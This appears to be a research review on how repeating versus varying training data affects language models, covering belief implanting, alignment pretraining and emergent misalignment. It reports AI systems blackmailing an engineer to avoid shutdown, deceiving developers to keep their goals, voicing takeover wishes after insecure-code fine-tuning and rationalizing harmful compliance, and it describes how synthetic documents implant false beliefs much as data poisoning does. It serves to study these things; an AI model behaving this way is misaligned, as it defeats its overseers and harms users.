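In their classic 2023 experiments, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the rest. When each person had a single biography, repeated many times in the same words, the models could recite it but rarely answered questions about it correctly. The models answered most questions correctly when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

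Suppose a biography always reads "She grew up by the sea, studied chemistry and was born in Porto." A model can learn to predict "Porto" from the words just before it, without connecting the city to the woman's name. It then can't use what it learned to answer when someone asks where she was born. Rewording the biography and reordering its facts remove that cue, so her name becomes the most reliable cue for the city.

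Models also store more facts when they see each one more often. Allen-Zhu and Li later found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100. Varied wording makes a model more likely to be able to use the facts it has stored, but it doesn't always help, as the Hubble experiments with paraphrased exam questions showed.

### Rewritten web text

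Rewording can also produce more training text from a web corpus. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a method called REWIRE. They started with web pages that had passed basic filters and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to work out the purpose of each page and write a better version. They then used a classifier to pick the best 10% of the original pages and the best 10% of the rewritten ones.

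The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The three models in each row trained on the same number of tokens. The models in the last two columns had twice as much unique text, so they made half as many passes over it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over raw text alone | Raw text | Raw and rewritten text | Twice as much raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
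| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 4 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 1 billion | 144 billion | 10 | 34.5 | 36.9 | 35.6 |
| 3 billion | 55.9 billion | 4 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 4 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion | 276 billion | 8 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 47.4 |

In every row, adding rewritten text beat repeating the raw text. It also beat adding new raw text, except at 3 billion parameters, where the mix did better (37.5) only after the researchers changed it to 60% raw and 40% rewritten. The benefit did not clearly depend on the number of repeats. With more passes, the gain over raw text alone rose from 1.0 to 2.4 points for the smallest model but fell from 2.5 to 2.3 for the largest.

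These results don't show that rewording a document is better than repeating it, because about 82% of the selected rewrites came from other documents, which the quality filter would have thrown away. The rewriting model could also add information that wasn't in the original page. In one published example, it rewrote a page of machine-generated nonsense about inserting Excel files into OneNote as working instructions.

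One baseline tests rewording more closely, because its language model only restated the knowledge in good web pages. Adding that text raised the score from 28.9 to 29.5 at 1 billion parameters and from 36.2 to 36.4 at 3 billion. Even this comparison isn't exact, since the restated pages came from a separately filtered collection. Still, it suggests that much of REWIRE's benefit comes from recovering discarded pages.

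At the two smaller sizes, models trained only on rewritten text scored 27.0 and 31.7, below models trained only on raw text. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, about 88,000 GPU hours for every 100 billion tokens, whereas repeating text requires no preparation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers can spread that compute over many models and epochs.

### Implanting a belief

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model on thousands of generated texts that all treat some claim as true. Safety researchers use this method to build models with known false beliefs, for example to test whether an auditor can find those beliefs. Data poisoning works much the same way, except that an attacker plants the documents.

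Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe facts taught through documents. One of their false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each kind, and wrote and revised them. The standard set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually for one epoch.

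The researchers then checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether its answers stayed consistent with the fact when challenged. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to test whether the model represented the fact as true.

Models kept most of the implanted beliefs when told that their training had included something false, and during four-turn debates with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile. Stricter probes, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, but failed on many of the plausible ones about recent events.

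The documents worked best when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with each other. Whether they looked realistic or cited credible people made little difference.

### Fewer documents, more passes

Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiments that bear most directly on repetition.

| What they changed | Distinct documents | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer documents, same number of training steps | 2,000 instead of 40,000 | 20 instead of 1 | Little loss for plausible facts; belief in one implausible fact fell from 80% to 50% |
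| More passes over the same documents | 40,000 | 10 instead of 1 | Much stronger belief, tested only with a very small weight update |
| Fewer kinds of document | 40,000 | Not varied | Little change on direct questions, much worse on indirect ones |

The first row suggests that repetition can replace many distinct documents when a fact is plausible. In separate runs with different corpus sizes, models usually began to accept a fact only once the corpus reached between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Since 20 passes over 2,000 documents were enough for plausible facts, the extra passes must have helped a good deal. For facts that conflict with the model's existing knowledge, new documents helped more than repeats.

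The second row is the only one that changes the number of passes while keeping the documents fixed. However, the researchers ran that experiment to find out how small a weight update could implant a belief. They limited the update to a rank-1 adapter, an add-on with very few trainable weights, which learned poorly in one epoch. Training for ten epochs made up most of the shortfall. The longer run also took ten times as many steps, so it shows that the small adapter needed more training, but not whether new documents would have worked better than repeated ones.

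The least varied corpus in the third row was 40,000 paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on it answered direct questions about as well as the others, but were worse at applying the fact to related problems. Paraphrases thus teach a model to state a fact, but documents of different kinds help it reason with that fact. In the baking example, a recipe, a safety manual and an oven repair guide connect the temperature to different things, which 40,000 versions of one description may not do.

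This also limits what we can conclude from the first row. A random sample of 2,000 documents would still include many kinds of document, so the result doesn't show that a developer could write one article and repeat it 40,000 times.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also varied how much distinct material their synthetic documents contained. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to believe whatever fact appears in a special field of its prompt. The model's rate of belief in facts outside the training set was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Each fact came with 200 to 500 documents, so more facts probably also meant more text. For comparison, they trained separate models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents for one epoch.

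*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents, or mixing them with unrelated text, left the model less biased toward the implanted subject. These changes also affected how well the model learned the intended belief. The excerpted tests varied the number of documents and the mixture, so they don't show whether repeating a small set would bring the bias back.

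### Documents about well-behaved AI

The same approach may also teach a model how to behave. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to act, training it on better examples might improve its behavior.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote questions in which an AI assistant chooses between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. About 1% of the training data consisted of documents they generated about AIs in similar situations. To test generalization, they used a second set of questions, based on textbooks, for which they generated no documents.

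| Training data | Harmful choices, questions with related documents | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and a larger effect than removing text about AI. Part of the effect remained after all the models went through the same chat and preference training. The model trained on good examples then chose the harmful action 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model, narrowing the gap from 36 percentage points to 22. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one, at 27%.

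These are two-choice questions on subjects very similar to those in the documents. The models were also too small for tests that require acting over many steps, so the scores measure a model's answers about what an AI should do more than how the model would act. The researchers trained only one model per condition.

Tice and colleagues call their method "upsampling", which often means repeating documents, but their totals imply that each model saw most of them about once. They generated 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens, split almost evenly into one set about good AI behavior and one about bad. Each model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens from one set, which is about the size of the whole set. The situations did repeat across documents. Each question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the good choice, in forms ranging from research papers to film summaries.

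The model may not have needed all 5.5 billion tokens. In another run, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good examples, during the final 1% of training. This model chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time before chat training and 15% of the time afterward, close to the 13% for the model trained on all 5.5 billion. Seeing the examples late in training gave it an advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. But if most of the 5.5 billion tokens added little, replacing many of them with repeats might do little harm.

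### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave and why. They trained models on these texts and then on ordinary chat transcripts. One test was a fictional scenario in which the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

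Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the texts were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good answers.

The content of the training data mattered more than its size. Training on 30 million tokens of transcripts in which the model behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts in which the model faced the dilemmas itself and explained its reasons.

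Kutasov and colleagues don't give the number of epochs, so we can't tell whether they repeated the documents. They report that the blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. A larger corpus contains more distinct text, but at a fixed number of epochs it also means more training. Training on 14 million tokens for 25 epochs involves as much training as one pass over 350 million, so comparing the two would separate the effect of more distinct text from the effect of more training.

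The biography experiments are a reason to expect the varied corpus to do better. A model that sees the same few documents many times might learn to recite the constitution without applying it. Kutasov and colleagues considered this risk and found that models with better recall of the constitution also behaved better in the blackmail test. But they deliberately varied their documents, using a pipeline that generated about a hundred types of document, then several thousand subtypes, and then the documents. Recall might be a poorer guide to behavior in a model trained on many copies of a few documents.

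Kutasov and colleagues found that fictional stories helped, while Tice and colleagues got much weaker results from stories than from documents about specific dilemmas. One of Tice and colleagues' story collections contained only 5,219 very long texts, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. They suspect that such stories use too many tokens on plot and scenery, or are too far removed from high-stakes choices. The small number of distinct stories might also have contributed to the weaker results.

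### Repeating a small corpus during pretraining

A developer with only a few hundred million tokens of such documents could still use them throughout pretraining by repeating them. Experiments on specialized subjects give some idea of the effect. Researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 5% of which came from a 300-million-token corpus of symbolic music, or about 33 passes through the corpus. After fine-tuning on the same music, the model predicted new music better than one that had first seen the corpus in fine-tuning, and it forgot less of its general knowledge.

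The music could be repeated more times before overfitting when most of the training text was something else, as with other scarce sources in a mixture. During fine-tuning on the music alone, the loss on new music began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining with 10% music, it began to rise only after roughly 17 to 23 passes.

For a corpus of 30 million tokens or fewer, repeating it throughout a long pretraining run could leave the final model worse than saving it for fine-tuning. With 30 million tokens, adding the corpus only in the last tenth of pretraining, for about seven passes, worked better. With 3 million tokens, even adding it that late meant about 67 passes, and the model overfitted.

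If the same limits apply to documents about behavior, Anthropic's largest corpus would be big enough to repeat throughout pretraining, while its 14 million tokens of stories would do better near the end of pretraining. But these experiments measured how well a model predicts text and answers questions about a subject. A model could predict new documents about honest AIs well without becoming more honest.

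### A comparison that would be cheap to run

The missing experiment on values would take little computing. Tice and colleagues have released their models and documents, and their late-training run used only 1 billion tokens. Their full runs took about 20,000 GPU hours each. At the same speed, a 1-billion-token run would take under 40 GPU hours, not counting the later chat training.

The experiment should use fewer than their 500 million tokens of good examples, because that amount brought harmful choices so close to zero that it would hide any difference between models. One model could train on 50 million tokens once, a second on a tenth of those documents ten times, and a third on the same tenth once. Ordinary text would fill the rest of each run. Comparing the first two models would show whether new documents work better than repeats, and comparing the last two would show what the repeats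 add.

How researchers choose the tenth also matters. Its roughly 6,800 documents could include two or three for each of the 2,671 situations, which would reduce the variety of wording, or about 250 for each of 27, which would reduce the variety of situations. Slocum and colleagues' results on indirect questions suggest that losing situations would hurt more, and researchers could test this with the held-out textbook questions.

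## Fine-tuning on narrow or few examples

Developers repeat data more readily in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because good examples are expensive and a pass over them takes little compute. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists some published recipes: the Olmo 3 team made two passes over its fine-tuning data, the DeepSeek-R1 developers two or three, and the LIMO project 15. For reasoning, repeating a small set can work far better than adding new examples. Training on a narrow set can also worsen a model's behavior on unrelated questions, and it is much less clear how repetition affects that risk.

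### Bad behavior from a narrow task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behavior, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

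The main experiment used a single epoch, as did many of the replications. Emergent misalignment is therefore mostly a single-pass finding.

### Misalignment late in a single pass

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 steps with batches of 128, and trained a second copy on secure code as a control. The models then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein used another language model to score the completions and measured misalignment as the difference between the two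 copies' scores.

GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly learned the task. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than its control. By then it had learned 93% of the task on average, but only 75% in one run. A developer could stop training there and lose little task performance, but the model might still be slightly misaligned, because a test with 720 completions per model can miss a small change. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default.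 This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping failed on a different dataset, which contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance. Several test categories concern harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice will do badly on them almost by definition.

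### More steps or more repeats

"Overtrained" in the paper's title means that training continued after the model had nearly learned the task, not that examples repeated. DeepSeek-V3.1 still matched its control at step 8, after 1,024 examples, and became misaligned while training on examples it had never seen.

It would be easy to read this as a warning against extra epochs. Extra epochs do add steps, but they add no new examples, and those two differences could push in opposite directions. Suppose a developer compares three runs with batches of 128:

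| Run | Distinct examples | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,024 | 1 | 8 |
| Long, fresh examples | 5,120 | 1 | 40 |
| Long, repeated examples | 1,024 | 5 | 40 |

Early stopping amounts to choosing the short run over the long run with fresh examples. Measuring the effect of repetition requires comparing the long run on fresh examples with the long run on repeated ones.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code for one epoch, and on subsets of 2,000 and 500 examples for more epochs (12 for the subset of 500) so that the number of steps stayed the same. The models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned. A plausible explanation is that a model can fit 500 answers partly by memorizing them, while thousands of different answers have little in common except that they harm the user. This result covers only insecure code, but it is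 a reason to doubt that repetition by itself makes emergent misalignment worse.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also followed a model over several epochs without a matched run on new examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, and one epoch raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40%. They then tried to prevent this by finding 20 internal features that control the behavior and penalizing the model for strengthening them. Across six kinds of training data, a strong penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average after one epoch. When they trained for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned.

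The evidence suggests that the model found other internal directions that produce the same behavior. A new search found more features that could control it, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower. A defense that passes its test after one epoch may therefore fail after several. But the experiment can't show whether the model needed more training steps or more exposures to the same advice.

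### How much depends on the data

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, hoping one would produce a model that learned the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no meaningful difference.

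The two groups measured learning differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the success of early stopping. A model can produce insecure code nearly every time while its loss on the training answers is still falling, so task success can level off well before the loss does. The kind of data also matters, since early stopping worked for insecure code but failed for medical advice, which is closer to the financial advice that Zhang and colleagues used.

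The link to training loss is harder to interpret when data repeats, because part of the drop in loss then comes from memorization. Memorizing the wording of a bad answer may not change behavior on other questions. Betley and colleagues' result with small subsets suggests that memorization does less damage than learning what the bad answers have in common.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could partly predict before any fine-tuning which test questions the fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. The closer the original model's activations on a question were to its average activations on the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They also rewrote the training data in another format while keeping its meaning, for example by turning medical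 advice into code that returns the same advice. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, reached a related conclusion with a grid of three subjects and four tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad summary of a medical text. Both results suggest that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, and that how far it spreads depends on what the examples resemble. If so, a developer who repeats a small set of examples should worry about how varied they are as well as how often they repeat.

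Some reported behavior comes from incidental features of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round. They did reproduce the original effect, so their criticism applies mainly to claims about how suddenly it appears and how easily developers can reverse it.

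Measurement adds more uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. Two models with similar rates can behave badly in different ways. A rate can also reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behavior.

### 128 passes over 400 examples

Kopiczko and colleagues studied a different kind of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reason from long worked solutions. They started from three pretrained models and took nested random subsets of 200 to 51,200 solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of subset size and number of epochs, up to 51,200 steps with one solution per step. For a fixed number of steps, more epochs meant fewer distinct solutions.

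The table shows the runs with 51,200 steps. Scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The third column is the share of tokens in the training solutions that the Olmo model predicted correctly.

| Passes | Distinct solutions | Olmo 3 7B, training tokens correct | Olmo 3 7B, score | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-4B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
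| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

On the individual tests, the Olmo model trained for 128 epochs on 400 solutions beat the one trained once on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points. The gains stopped around when the model had memorized its training solutions. Further training did not harm Olmo, but it made both Qwen models worse, and the smallest model peaked after eight epochs. Developers could therefore watch accuracy on the training tokens and stop once it approaches 100%.

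Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate using the single-epoch run and kept that rate for the model's other runs, so the setup did not favor repetition. Repetition also caused no extra forgetting. Many passes over 200 solutions lowered the score on a broad knowledge test less than equally long training on new solutions did.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with larger batches. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 640 steps. Eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. New examples also helped, since eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times larger, reached 66.0%.

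### Why nobody can explain it yet

Repeating a token in pretraining helps at most about as much as adding a fresh one, but here repeating a solution helps much more. Held-out loss is also not a guide to accuracy here. As the number of epochs grew, the loss on Kopiczko and colleagues' held-out solutions rose substantially, which would normally be a sign of overfitting, but accuracy on the reasoning tests improved. A model can get better at reaching the right answer even as it gets worse at predicting another model's wording.

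Part of the gain in scores comes from learning to finish answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, since an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, while models trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. If those rates apply to the Olmo runs in the table, the single-epoch model got roughly 70% of its finished answers right, and the 32-epoch model about 44%. Easy questions are more likely to produce a finished answer, so this doesn't show that the single-epoch model is better at reasoning.

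In another experiment, the model learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from solutions with right ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. But this doesn't explain why repetition works better than a single pass, which is still an open problem. In a single pass over 51,200 solutions, the model trains on just as many complete solutions as in 128 passes over 400, and the solutions are more varied, so it should have at least as good a chance to learn how to reason at length and then stop.

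Repetition had a similar advantage in Charton and Kempe's arithmetic experiments, where models learned some tasks only when trained on repeated examples. Nobody has shown that the two effects have the same cause.

### Reusing prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, repeating a prompt doesn't repeat the training text, because the model writes new answers each time. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question, gives each a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and calculates

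A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, so a question is useful for as long as the model sometimes gets it wrong.

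Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times they repeated each mathematics problem. Up to 25 repeats did not significantly change accuracy on new problems, but at 100 repeats the model clearly overfitted.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, adding a second problem in some runs. With one well-chosen example, accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with 1,209 examples that included it. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one mathematics problem can also improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

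One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training seems mainly to have made existing abilities more reliable. The original model could already do nearly every step of the sail problem, and the recorded answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Wang and colleagues found that for some examples, most of the improvement may have come from fixing the format of the model's answers. Training with a bonus for varied output and no reward for correct answers also raised accuracy by 27 points.

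Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but accuracy on other problems kept improving for well over 1,000 steps. This resembles grokking, but Wang and colleagues traced the gains mainly to the reward signal, whereas grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay. Overfitting began only after about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million sampled answers. The model then mixed its solution to the training problem with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems remained readable and mostly as accurate as before.

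This tolerance has limits. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts the model solves about half the time. Learning was faster at first, but aggressive reuse could make it level off earlier. Reusing the answers is riskier. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) examines training in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores them. With 15 batches of answers, using each batch once gave an average score of 51.8, while using each four times gave 48.5. Studies of repetition in this kind of training should therefore report how often they used each prompt and each answer.

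### Safety after heavy repetition

The main experiments by Kopiczko, Wang, Tan and their colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests after 128 epochs of training or a million attempts at one problem.

Ren and colleagues did test safety after eight epochs. Training on long mathematical solutions made all three of their models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models often rationalized complying, for example by reasoning that the information was for educational purposes. Such rationalizations appeared in 67% of one model's responses to harmful requests, up from 6% before training. When the researchers removed the long reasoning from the same solutions and kept only the final explanations, the figure was 31% and compliance rose much less. Both versions used the same number of epochs, so repetition alone can't explain the increase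 in compliance. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports large shifts in refusals after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but it compares training methods, not amounts of repetition.

In their main comparison of eight passes with one, Ren and colleagues used nine tests of reasoning and general ability, none of which measures compliance with harmful requests. They also started from models that had not had safety training. The closest evidence on repetition itself is still Betley and colleagues' comparison, which involved 12 passes over deliberately harmful data. That evidence may not apply to harmless reasoning data, where the concern is that training makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, not that the model learns harmful behavior from the examples.

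Kopiczko and colleagues' design would suit a direct test, since each of their runs took at most a day on one GPU. Researchers could start from a model with safety training and compare training on 400 solutions seen 128 times with training on 51,200 seen once. They would have to count unfinished answers separately, because a single-epoch model that rarely finishes an answer would give fewer complete harmful ones and could look safer for that reason alone. They should also test the models again after further ordinary fine-tuning, because *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* found that damage from repeated solutions may not show until then.
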